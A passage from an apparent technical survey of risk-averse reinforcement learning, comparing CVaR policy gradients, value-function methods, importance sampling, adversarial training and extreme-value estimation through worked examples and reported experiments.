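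The threshold and the predictions also change as the policy improves. The method adds correction terms for this, but the proof that the gradient is unbiased assumes both are fixed. Kim and Min also tested the method in stock trading, where it earned a higher cumulative return than the alternatives. The objective there was the mean plus a tenth of the CVaR, so the result is weak evidence about tail losses. Their later paper, *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (2026), applies the idea to a value-based algorithm.

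### Adding a gradient for quantiles

CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels between 0 and α. Luo and Delage use this to write the same objective twice:

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α).

The value is the same for every ω, but the two terms give different gradient estimates. The first uses the ordinary CVaR policy gradient, while the second uses a Bellman-like equation for VaR, which lets a value function learn quantiles of the future return from every transition.

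For each episode, the method draws a starting level β between 0 and α and looks up the corresponding quantile of the return. At every state, it tracks how much more return is needed to reach that quantile and converts this amount back into a level. An action has a positive advantage if it lowers the chance of falling short. For example, if the current level is 0.05 and the estimated quantile is −40, an action after which the return falls below −40 with probability 0.02 has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, while one with a probability of 0.20 has an advantage of −0.15. Good trajectories therefore contribute directly, because they show which actions make a shortfall less likely.

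In the experiments, the value function stored ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. At α = 0.1, every starting level rounds to 0.05, so the average over the tail reduces to a single quantile. An α of 0.01 would need a much finer grid, and estimating the lowest quantiles would again depend on rare outcomes.

Luo and Delage assume that some policy based only on the current state is optimal for VaR. They show that such a policy maximises the new objective once its own value function is known. It remains an open question whether training reaches that policy from an arbitrary start. In two of their three tasks, they reduced ω to zero during training, so the later stages use the ordinary CVaR policy gradient and keep its convergence properties.

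Restricting the agent to the current state can worsen its performance. In the two-leg trip from the first section, the best plan takes the risky route only after an early loss and has a CVaR of −7. An agent with no memory can do no better than −8. Predictive CVaR gradients have the same restriction, but return capping in its original form does not.

### The 2026 comparison

Luo and Delage compared all four methods, with 10 runs per task and 20 episodes per update.

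| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lunar landing, α = 0.2 | Pendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | High return, but not every run took the safe path | High return, but did not settle on the safe side | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the plain method | Faster than the plain method, slower than the others |
| Predictive gradient | Improved at first, then failed | No reasonable policy | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
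| CVaR and VaR gradient | Settled quickly on the safe path | High return, nearly always on the safe side | High return and avoided the noise |

Return capping learned quickly but did not always become risk-averse. In the 2025 experiments, it had found the safe path in every run of the continuous maze. These results are compatible because Luo and Delage implemented the method differently.

The most important change was probably fixing the cap throughout training, at 0 in the maze, 270 in lunar landing and 230 for the pendulum. The maze value was the VaR of the best policy, the same setting that had led Mead and colleagues' runs to the short path.

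A fixed cap can also weaken the incentive to avoid risk. In this version of lunar landing, the risky side adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. For an agent that otherwise returns 270, that noise lowers the capped mean by about 40 points. At a return of 200 the reduction is 14, and at 100 it is 2, so an agent that is still learning to land has almost no reason to prefer the safe side. On the pendulum task the cap may have been too low, because an agent that balances for all 300 steps earns 300 and could lose 70 points to noise before its capped return changed.

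The maze networks also received only the agent's position, not the running total. After a lucky draw on the noisy square, the total is so far above the cap that the remaining steps don't lower the capped total, but after an unlucky draw each step lowers it by a point. A value function based only on position has to average these cases.

Luo and Delage also removed PPO's limit on the size of updates so that all the policy gradients would use the same kind of step, and they mention this as a reason results may differ. Mead and colleagues had reused each maze batch six times, with 10,000 steps per batch in the continuous version. However, Luo and Delage set the discount factor to 1 for return capping, which is more faithful to the theory than the 0.99 used in 2025, because the adjusted rewards no longer add up to the capped return once they are discounted.

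No experiment has separated these effects or compared the combined gradient with return capping that uses a low, adaptive cap. So far, only the researchers who designed the combined gradient have reported good results for it.

### The remaining factor of 1/α

These methods can greatly reduce the waste in the plain CVaR policy gradient and often prevent it from stalling. They still need about 1/(αε²) episodes in the worst case, because that requirement applies to every algorithm that samples outcomes at their natural rate.

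Under return capping with the right cap, a policy whose CVaR is ε below the best policy's can have a capped mean that is only αε lower. Capping also reduces the variance of the return, to about α when returns lie between 0 and 1. Detecting the difference therefore still takes about α/(αε)² = 1/(αε²) episodes, as before. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for the gradient, where N trajectories give an effective sample size of αN. A value function can apply what the agent learns from one crash to similar states, but it cannot provide information about a kind of crash that no episode contained.

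The experiments hardly test this limit. They use α between 0.05 and 0.2, and bad outcomes are common once the agent enters the risky region. In Luo and Delage's maze, the agent loses more than 30 points on about one in six visits to the noisy square. In the other maze, the guard is present in a fifth of episodes. These hazards are far more common than a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, and an agent can learn to avoid either one after a few dozen visits.

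The tasks are also small, and their designers added noise or penalties to one clearly marked region to make it easy to see whether the agent had learned to avoid it. Even a test this simple is hard to design. Luo and Delage dropped the two robot tasks from the 2024 study because an agent could earn a high return while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what risk-averse behaviour should look like. That also makes the mixture policy's success on those robots harder to interpret. In work on four-legged robots, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) mentions return capping but instead maximises the average return subject to a limit on CVaR.

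## Value-function methods that learn risk from every transition

Return capping and the related policy gradient methods use every trajectory in a batch, but they discard the batch after one or a few updates and collect another. A value function can keep learning from old data as long as the environment stays the same. It can also combine parts of different trajectories, which helps when bad outcomes are rare.

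### How a value function saves data

Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, Q-learning shifts the estimate a little towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The target does not depend on the policy that chose action a, so the agent can store transitions and replay them long after its policy has changed.

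Suppose delivery vehicles make ten trips from each of ten depots. Every trip passes the same junction and has a 5% chance of crashing after it. The ten trips from any one depot have a 60% chance of including no crash. A value function estimates what follows the junction from all 100 trips, which have a 0.6% chance of including no crash. If any trip crashes, the estimate for every depot reflects the danger.

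For static CVaR, however, the vehicle's best action at the junction depends on how much return it still needs. The augmented state records this as a continuous tally b, so the agent needs a separate estimate for every value of b. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, warn that ordinary Q-learning can be inefficient here because the agent may have to experience the same transition many times with different tallies. The reward also comes only at the end of the episode, and Q-learning passes it back one step at a time.

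### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning, which did poorly in the Guarded Maze, learns the distribution of returns without keeping a tally. A common version stores N quantiles of the return for each state and action. It trains each quantile toward the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next state.

To learn the 5% quantile, the agent raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step when a target lies above it and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when a target lies below. These updates balance when 5% of targets lie below the estimate. Every transition therefore updates the estimate of the lower tail, although most move it only slightly.

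With 100 quantiles at levels 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the lowest five. At α = 0.01 only one quantile remains, and it can miss a disaster. If an action returns −1,000 in four episodes out of 1,000 and 10 otherwise, its CVaR at 0.01 is −394, but its quantile at level 0.005 is 10. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from the spacing of the quantiles.

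### Why acting on the learned CVaR can fail

In 2018, Dabney and co-authors proposed using these distributions to choose the action with the best CVaR in each state, and others adopted the method. Lim and Malik proved that it can fail to optimise either static or recursive CVaR, even when the best policy needs no memory.

A numerical example illustrates the kind of small problem used in their proof. A gamble returns 0 if two independent mishaps, each with probability 0.1, both occur, and 1 otherwise. It returns 0 in 1% of episodes, so its static CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.8. Its recursive CVaR is 0 because the probability of each mishap is greater than α.

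- If the agent must choose at the start between the gamble and a certain 0.02, the best choice for recursive CVaR is the certain 0.02. The distributional method calculates a CVaR of 0.8 from the full distribution and takes the gamble.
- If the agent chooses only after the first mishap, the best plan for static CVaR is to continue with the gamble. The distributional method now sees a 10% chance of failure, calculates a CVaR of 0 and takes the 0.02. The static CVaR of the whole episode is then 0.02 instead of 0.8.

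In the second case, the method applies the 5% level to what follows the first mishap, although only 10% of episodes have a mishap. The worst 5% of all episodes make up half of that 10%, so the appropriate level at that point is 50%.

### Lim and Malik's correction

Lim and Malik use the tally again but still store only one distribution per state and action. The agent starts with the action that has the best CVaR and sets b to that action's VaR. After each reward, it updates b in the usual way and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below b, which it calculates from the stored quantiles. Training uses the same rule to choose the next action in each target.

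In the second case above, an agent with the right distribution starts with b = 1. After the first mishap, the expected shortfall is 0.1 for the gamble and 0.98 for the certain payment, so the agent correctly continues with the gamble.

The theory covers only problems in which some optimal policy depends on the current state alone, because the stored distributions do not vary with b. Even for these problems, Lim and Malik show that the right solution is stable but not whether learning reaches it. In the same example, learning could get stuck if the agent begins with the distribution of the cautious plan. That distribution has a VaR of 0.02, so b is 0.02. The certain payment then leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves a shortfall of 0.002. The agent therefore keeps taking the payment, which reproduces the distribution it started with.

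The correction helped in experiments. One task had three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Because good and bad draws partly cancel over three steps, the riskier reward is the better choice at every step once α exceeds roughly 0.6. The uncorrected method evaluates the last choice by itself, so it picks the safer reward there until α exceeds roughly 0.8.

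Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices fitted to ten large US stocks, and tested the agents on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The corrected method had a better CVaR than both the uncorrected and the risk-neutral methods, especially at low α. However, each stock had only ten real test episodes, so the worst fifth contains just two. In the Atari game Asterix at α = 0.25, the uncorrected method had a worse mean and CVaR than the risk-neutral agent after 30 million steps, while the corrected method had the best CVaR overall.

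### An exact equation for VaR

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, changed the objective to static VaR, for which tracking a risk level does work. Let q(s, α, a) be the best achievable VaR at level α after taking action a in state s. Then

q(s, α, a) = VaR_α[ r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) ],

where u is a random level, uniform between 0 and 1. Reading a quantile function at a random level is a standard way to draw from a distribution, so the random u turns the quantiles at s′ back into random returns.

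The equation picks the best next action separately for every level u, although there may be no single policy that achieves all of those quantiles. This is not a problem for VaR, which depends only on how likely the return is to reach a target. From each possible next state, the agent should maximise its chance of earning the rest of the target, and doing so does not limit its choices in other states. CVaR also depends on how far the return falls short, so this argument does not apply to it.

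In the two-leg trip from the first section, optimizing VaR instead of CVaR leads to a worse CVaR. At α = 0.10 the best VaR is 10, because always taking route A returns 10 in 90.25% of trips. The agent therefore accepts the risk of a crash after a clean first leg. That policy has a CVaR of −15, compared with −7 for the CVaR-optimal plan.

Hau and colleagues learn q by applying quantile updates to individual transitions, with risk levels on a grid. Rounding the levels down gives a value that the resulting policy is sure to achieve, and rounding them up gives an upper limit on what any policy can achieve. The grid has to be much finer than α. With 16 levels, α = 0.05 rounds down to zero, and the guarantee is only the worst possible return. With 4,096 levels and α = 0.25, the guaranteed value in an inventory problem was 967.6 and the upper limit was 970.1.

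Hau and colleagues tested the equation on seven small problems of 100 steps each. The policies it produced had the highest 25% quantile in five problems and tied for the highest in the other two. The table shows four of the seven problems.

| Task | Nested VaR equation | Distributional VaR | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −9.11 | −9.20 | −9.72 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −18.21 | −2.95 |
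| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| RiverSwim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |

The distributional method reapplies VaR in each state, and in two of these tasks it did worse than ignoring risk. This comparison covers the quality of the final policies, not the amount of data needed to learn them. In a separate test, the Q-learning estimates approached the values from exact planning as the number of samples grew.

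Hau and colleagues also proved that a slightly smoothed version of the algorithm converges if the agent keeps trying every combination of time step, state, risk level and action. They smoothed it because the estimates could oscillate between several valid answers when a quantile is not unique. The theorem does not establish how many samples convergence takes. Luo and Delage add that the policy may be hard to learn reliably with neural networks, because the agent needs accurate values to work out both its current risk level and the right action at that level.

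### Rewarding each reduction in the shortfall

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) keeps static CVaR and the tally but changes when the agent receives its reward. In the usual augmented problem, the reward never arrives if the episode never ends, and an estimate of zero everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation, so an algorithm that starts from zero would learn nothing. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee excludes this solution by restricting the value functions to a special unbounded class, a restriction that is hard to enforce in Q-learning or a neural network.

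Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent for each change in the shortfall. In terms of the tally b, the adjusted reward is

(b)+ − (b − r)+,

after which b becomes (b − r)/γ. In an example from their paper, γ is 0.5 and b starts at 0:

| Step | Reward | b before | Adjusted reward | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The discounted return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so it falls short of zero by 0.25. The discounted adjusted rewards also add up to −0.25.

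Without discounting, this is the reward that return capping uses. Unlike return capping, the method of Muni and colleagues divides the tally by γ at every step, which keeps the sum exact when later rewards count for less. The new values stay bounded, and repeated Bellman updates converge to the right solution from any bounded starting point.

Their Q-learning algorithm also removes the need to repeat transitions with different tallies. Like CVaR-UCBVI, it uses each observed transition to update every value of b on a grid. One training run therefore covers all risk levels, because α only affects which b the agent starts with. (With 5,000 grid values, one transition produces 5,000 updates, but they all share the same random next state. A single crash still provides only one observation of how often crashes happen.)

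Muni and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4 × 5 grid where a robot must reach a goal. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. A quarter of moves go in an unintended direction. They trained for 75,000 episodes with 5,000 values of b, repeated this 10 times, and evaluated each policy over 10,000 episodes. As α fell, the robot switched from a short corridor to a longer route and entered fewer craters. At small α, its CVaR was better than a risk-neutral policy's. The results closely matched exact planning except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes and the learned policies varied more.

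This is good evidence that the algorithm finds the right policy, but weaker evidence that it saves data. The grid has only 80 combinations of cell and action, and Muni and colleagues did not compare the algorithm's data requirements with those of another CVaR learning method. Training episodes also started from any safe cell, which makes exploration easier.

At lower risk levels α, the grid for b must be finer to guarantee the same accuracy, which takes more computation. With spacing Δ, the bound on the CVaR error is γΔ/((1 − γ)α). In the experiment, γ was 0.9 and Δ about 0.044, so the bound is about 8 points at α = 0.05 and 40 at α = 0.01, for returns between −100 and 0. The actual error may be far smaller, and in Muni and colleagues' tests the gap between the upper and lower estimates shrank as the grid became finer. A neural network could take b as a continuous input and avoid the grid,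 but they have not tested this.

### Mini-batch risk measures

With recursive risk, the agent needs no tally, but it has to estimate the risk of the next state at every step. The value of one observed next state is an unbiased estimate of the average, which is what a risk-neutral agent needs, but a single observation generally doesn't give an unbiased estimate of risk. CVaR is an exception because the agent can treat the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula as part of its action, which leaves an ordinary expectation to estimate (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*).

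Their solution is to choose a risk measure that is easy to estimate. They define the risk-adjusted value as the expected lowest value among N sampled next states, so the lowest value in any one set of N samples is an unbiased estimate. N stays fixed and can be as small as 2. The designer can also mix this measure with the ordinary mean.

On route A, with its 5% chance of a crash, the measure has these values:

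| N | Value of route A | Choice against a certain 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | A |
| 2 | 8.1 | A |
| 3 | 7.1 | A |
| 4 | 6.3 | B |
| 14 | −0.2 | B |

A small N therefore makes the measure only mildly risk-averse. It takes 13 or 14 next states for route A to look as bad as it does under CVaR at α = 0.10. The measure can weight the very worst outcomes by up to N times their probability, while CVaR weights them by 1/α times their probability, so N would have to be 20 to match CVaR at α = 0.05.

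Ruszczyński and Zhang combine the measure with a value function that is linear in d features of the state and action, so the agent can generalise to states it has not visited. For N of at least 2, they proved a regret bound of order

d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K

over K episodes of H steps. The power of N appears because one step of the risk measure can magnify an average error by up to N, and these factors multiply over the episode. At N = 2 and H = 8, the factor is 128. At N = 20 it is 1.28 billion. Mixing in the mean reduces it: with equal weights and N = 2, each step contributes 1.5 instead of 2, for a factor of about 17. The bound needs an accurate linear model, which the designer has to supply through the choice of features.

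The agent also has to observe N independent next states from the same state and action, then continue from one of them. This is possible in a simulator that can save and restore its state, but not with a real car on a road.

In one experiment, an agent assigned eight workers to eight jobs that arrived one at a time with random values. With N = 2 and equal weights, the standard deviation of the total reward fell from 0.608 to 0.585, while the mean fell from 2.449 to 2.432. In an eight-stage investment problem, the standard deviation fell by about 3% and the mean by 0.4%. These effects are small, partly because N = 2 is a mild setting and partly because the risk in the assignment problem is hard to control, as Ruszczyński and Zhang note. They report no average over the worst outcomes, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures.

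### Optimism as an exploration aid

A value function can only learn from transitions the agent has experienced. If the first few tries of an action go badly, a risk-averse agent may never try it again. Keramati, Dann and colleagues (2019) address this in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* by using optimism, as CVaR-UCBVI does, but they apply it to the estimated return distributions.

An agent can make a distribution optimistic by moving some probability from its worst outcomes to the best possible return, and moving less as the number of tries n grows. If the agent moves 1/√n, then after ten trips on route A with one crash it moves 0.32, which removes the crash from the estimate, so it tries the route again. As n grows, the estimated crash probability approaches 0.05. At α = 0.10, the agent prefers route B once that probability exceeds 0.015, which takes about 800 trips and 40 crashes.

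A shift of this size is too large for rare events because the observed crash rate varies much less than 1/√n. Hoeffding's inequality gave loose bounds for CVaR-UCBVI for the same reason. If the shift were one standard deviation of that rate, the agent would switch after about 40 trips and two crashes on average, although a careful designer would use a larger margin.

Keramati and colleagues guarantee that the estimates converge when the policy is fixed, but not in general when the agent is also improving its policy for CVaR. They also give theoretical evidence that their operator produces optimistic CVaR estimates. Lim and Malik's counterexamples apply to this method too, because it chooses actions by the CVaR of the learned distribution in each state. Lim and Malik suggest adding this kind of optimism to their corrected algorithm, which would let the agent explore while tracking the return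 it still needs.

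## Sampling bad outcomes more often

The methods described so far sample bad outcomes at their natural rate. An engineer who controls the training environment can make these outcomes more frequent, for example by having the car ahead brake hard in every second episode, and then correct for the change when training the agent. The 1/α lower bounds do not cover this technique, which is called importance sampling.

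### Oversampling and reweighting

Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to raise the crash rate on route A from 0.05 to 0.5. The learner corrects for the change by weighting each trip by its natural probability divided by its new one. A crash gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a normal trip a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. In 100 trips, about 50 crashes then count as 5, the number expected at the natural rate. This weighted total varies much less from one set of trips to the next than the number of crashes would at the natural rate.

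At α = 0.10, estimating the CVaR of route A from 100 ordinary trips gives a typical error of 4.4. With 100 trips at the higher crash rate, the error is 1.0, which would take 1,900 ordinary trips to match. The reduction in trips grows as crashes become rarer. If the natural crash rate were 0.001, oversampling crashes to a rate of 0.5 would cut the number of trips needed to estimate the CVaR about a thousandfold.

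To compute the weights, the engineer must already know the natural crash rate. Estimating that rate from ordinary trips would take as many trips as before. Oversampling the wrong conditions can also make the estimate noisier. If the new settings make some other hazard ten times rarer, each occurrence has a weight of 10, and a single episode can dominate the estimate.

### The gain from sampling only the tail

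Greenberg and colleagues worked out how much the CVaR policy gradient would gain if every trajectory came from the worst fraction α. Let H be the contribution of one trajectory to the gradient, which is zero outside the tail, and let g be the true gradient. Under ordinary sampling, H has a variance of E[H²] − g². Sampling only from the tail makes each tail trajectory 1/α times as likely, so each has a weight of exactly α. The expected gradient stays the same, and the variance becomes

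αE[H²] − g² ≤ α(E[H²] − g²).

At α = 0.05, 400 trajectories from the tail are at least as informative as 8,000 ordinary ones, so sampling from the tail cancels the loss from discarding 95% of each batch.

In practice the gain is smaller. The result assumes that the learner knows the VaR exactly, but the tail changes whenever the policy does. The engineer can also adjust only some of the randomness. In the Guarded Maze, a simulator can change how often a guard appears and how large its penalty is, but the agent's starting point and the noise in its movements also affect the return. Even the adjusted samples may not match the tail, since raising the mean of the guard's penalty makes large penalties more common without ruling out small ones.

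### The cross-entropy sampler

CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), the algorithm that Greenberg and colleagues designed, learns which conditions to oversample. The designer first describes part of the environment's randomness by a context, such as the presence and penalty of the guard. Only the sampler uses the context, and the agent never observes it. With 400 episodes per update, the algorithm

1. draws 80 contexts from their natural distribution, as a reference batch, and 320 from the sampler's current distribution;
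2. plays the episodes, giving reference episodes a weight of 1 and the others their natural probability divided by their probability under the sampler, clipped to between 1/5 and 5;
3. estimates the VaR from the reference episodes;
4. refits the sampler to the contexts of the worst episodes;
5. updates the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient.

The refitting step is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for simulating rare events. It fits the adjustable distribution to the tail by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and the solution is often a simple weighted average. If guards appear in 70% of the worst maze episodes by weight, the sampler places a guard in 70% of its next episodes. Because few early episodes reach the true tail, the sampler starts with roughly the worst 20% of its own batch and moves towards the tail over several updates. In a separate test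 with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two updates were enough to move the sampler's average from 0.5 to about 0.05, the average of the lowest tenth.

The reference batch also keeps the sampler from concentrating on one hazard after the agent has learned to avoid it. Once the maze agent stopped taking the short path, guards no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually went back to sampling them at their natural frequency.

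The reference batch is small for estimating a VaR, though. At α = 0.01, the VaR of 80 returns is simply the lowest one. Clipping keeps extreme weights from destabilising training, at the price of some bias. (Weighting each episode against the combined distribution of both batches would have kept every weight below 5 without bias.)

### Why the sampler needs a soft-risk schedule

Sampling harder conditions does not cure blindness to success, because the optimiser would still discard the good episodes. CeSoR therefore trains the policy at a softer risk level α′, which falls in a straight line from 1 to the target:

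α′ = max{ α, 1 − (1 − α)m/(0.8M) },

where m is the current update and M the total number. In the maze, with M = 250 and α = 0.05, α′ is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200. The last 50 updates use the target level. Early in training the optimiser receives nearly all trajectories, so a flat tail cannot remove the gradient.

Greenberg and colleagues tested the sampler and the schedule separately in the maze, and found that the agent learned the long path only when the two were combined. With the sampler alone, the agent failed as it had under the plain CVaR gradient, because no long-path episodes reached the optimiser. The optimiser did receive them when the schedule was used alone, but the agent settled on the short path before α′ was low enough to discourage it, as after a warm start.

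In the tests, the short path returns about 10.4 on average without a guard, and the long path about 2. The guard lowers the short path's average return by 6.4, entirely through the worst episodes, so at level α′ the short path returns roughly 10.4 − 6.4/α′. The long path becomes better once α′ drops below about 0.76, around update 50, so the agent probably has to keep exploring until then.

It is less clear why the sampler helps the agent through this period. Greenberg and colleagues say that it preserves risk aversion while α′ is high, but exact weights would cancel the sampler's effect on the expected gradient. At α′ = 1, that gradient is risk-neutral no matter how many guards appear. Clipping may be part of the explanation, since it raises an exact weight of 0.05 to 0.2, making that condition count four times as much as it should. Less noisy gradients after update 50 may also help, but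 the ablations do not separate the two effects.

### Driving and server allocation

The driving game is a harder test, with α = 0.01. The agent follows another car for 30 seconds and must stay close without hitting it. It observes the lead car's position and speed after a 0.7-second delay. The lead car picks a random action 20 times per episode, with a 0.002 probability of an emergency brake each time. About 4% of episodes therefore contain one, or about 16 in an ordinary batch of 400.

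CeSoR's sampler learned to generate emergency braking and turns more often, until the average return in its episodes was close to the CVaR under natural conditions. After 500 updates, the agent's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. The agent stayed farther from the car ahead, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had.

In the server-allocation task, CeSoR kept five servers running and added more when demand surged. Compared with the risk-neutral agent, its CVaR cost was 44% lower and its average cost only 7% higher. Its CVaR cost was also 17% lower than the plain CVaR gradient's. The sampler suited this task poorly because it could not make a surge likely in each episode without often producing several. It still helped with most settings, but failed when it refitted to the worst 30% of episodes instead of the worst 20%.

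In both tasks, the full algorithm beat each of its halves alone, in both mean and CVaR. The published uncertainty intervals come from resampling episodes rather than repeating training runs, so they do not measure how often training would succeed. The hazards are only moderately rare. If an emergency brake had a probability of one in a million per action, an ordinary batch of 400 would contain one about once in 125 updates, and the sampler would have almost nothing to learn from.

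### Adversaries that choose harsh conditions

A second learning agent can also search for dangerous conditions. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an adversary applies disturbing forces and earns whatever the main agent loses. This produces trajectories from the worst part of the distribution. Stronger forces correspond to lower percentiles, but very strong forces make learning unstable. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version in which the two agents take turns controlling a vehicle. The adversary gets a bonus for actions with uncertain results because these are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

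Mead and colleagues object that it is hard to tell how risk-averse such training makes the agent. A limit on force does not translate into a risk level α. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACReL*, avoid this problem by limiting probabilities instead. Their adversary can multiply the probability of each possible next state, but the product of these factors over an episode must not exceed a budget η. The best policy against the best adversary then satisfies

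max over π of min over ν of E[J^η(π, ν)] = max over π of CVaR_{1/η}[J(π)],

where π is the agent's policy, ν the adversary's policy, J the ordinary return and J^η the return under the adversary's changes. This is the imagined opponent from the reweighting formula for CVaR, turned into a learning agent. The training data need no correcting weights, because the average under the worst allowed reweighting is the CVaR itself.

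For two trips on route A at α = 0.05, the budget is 20. The adversary can use all of it to make the first trip certain to crash, which leaves the second trip at its natural average of 9. The total is −1, which equals the static CVaR from the first section.

Godbout and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the shortest route runs beside lava and 10% of moves are random. They trained for up to 5 million steps with 10 random seeds. As α fell from 1 to 0.04 and 0.01, the agents stayed further from the lava. Their policies were about as close to the true optimum as those of a distributional method, and closer at α = 0.04. Some runs of both methods failed.

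This shows that the adversary can produce the intended caution, but not that it saves data. Two of every three updates trained the adversary instead of the agent. The guarantee that training converges also assumes convex rewards and transitions, which few realistic tasks have. The adversary must also read and change the transition probabilities, so the method needs full access to a simulator's internals.

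### Extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for floods and insurance losses, takes a different approach. It leaves the sampling alone and uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate what the very worst ones look like. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which

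P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this distribution to estimate CVaR during training. With losses as negative returns, the average loss over the worst α is approximately

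u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(loss > u)/α.

If α is 0.002, a batch of 2,000 episodes contains only four outcomes from the tail. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a lower threshold u uses more of the batch. If 10% of losses exceed u, the fit can use 200 of them. The average loss in the worst fraction α of episodes is then estimated as u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ/(1 − ξ) − 1), where σ and ξ are the fitted scale and shape, and s = 0.1/α = 50. For u = 20, σ = 5 and ξ = 0.4, this average loss is about 107, so the CVaR of the return is about −107.

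The estimate is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With the same σ, it is 80 at ξ = 0.3 and 151 at ξ = 0.5, and an error of 0.1 in ξ is normal when fitting 200 excesses by maximum likelihood. Errors in σ usually offset part of the effect, because the estimates of σ and ξ tend to err in opposite directions. A higher threshold makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer data. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold automatically with goodness-of-fit tests, and use the ordinary CVaR estimate if no threshold passes.

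In the main application, a bank hedges an option it has sold by choosing what share of a particular risk to offset. With α = 0.001 and batches of 1,000 simulated paths, the ordinary estimate uses only one outcome. Over 100 runs, the extreme-value method came much closer to the best share than the ordinary method did, though its advantage was smaller with 10,000 paths. Neither method converged exactly, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

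The method re-estimated CVaR separately for each policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (October 2026) removed this limit by differentiating the fitted formula directly, with the threshold held fixed. They trained networks to hedge an option that pays out only if the share price rises by more than 40% in about three months. The price usually moves smoothly, and only about 2.5% of paths contain a jump. They tested the networks on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts. The table shows the hedging losses, where lower is better.

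| Test paths | Statistic | Ordinary CVaR estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme | Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. In a comparison over four training runs, though, both methods reached a similar CVaR at α = 0.001, the quantity they were trained on, and the extreme-value method differed mainly in needing fewer passes through the data. The extreme paths are those with the largest payouts, not necessarily those with the largest hedging losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against reading the advantage on these paths as an equal reduction in overall risk.

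Others have applied the same idea to value functions. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits the tail of the return distribution for each state and action. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also models extreme events with a generalised Pareto tail.

Extreme value theory can work with ordinary records because it needs no control over the environment, but it assumes that disasters are larger versions of moderately bad outcomes. This is plausible for trading losses, where a fall of 5% and one of 20% can have similar causes. It fails completely on route A, because normal trips all return 10 and give no information about a crash at −10. Data on hard braking may help an engineer estimate how often a car nearly crashes, but is much less useful for estimating how bad a collision would be.

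### What oversampling requires

CeSoR works only if the designer can set some of the conditions. Simulators usually allow this, and physical tests sometimes do. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that a company collecting data for a self-driving car could drive more often at dangerous hours, although it could not control when pedestrians step into the road.

A learned model can replace a controllable environment. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) trains a diffusion model on ordinary experience. The model turns random noise into a realistic trajectory over many small steps. At each step, the method pushes the trajectory towards a lower predicted return, by an amount chosen to keep the total reweighting within the CVaR limit of 1/α. The agent then trains on these synthetic bad trajectories.

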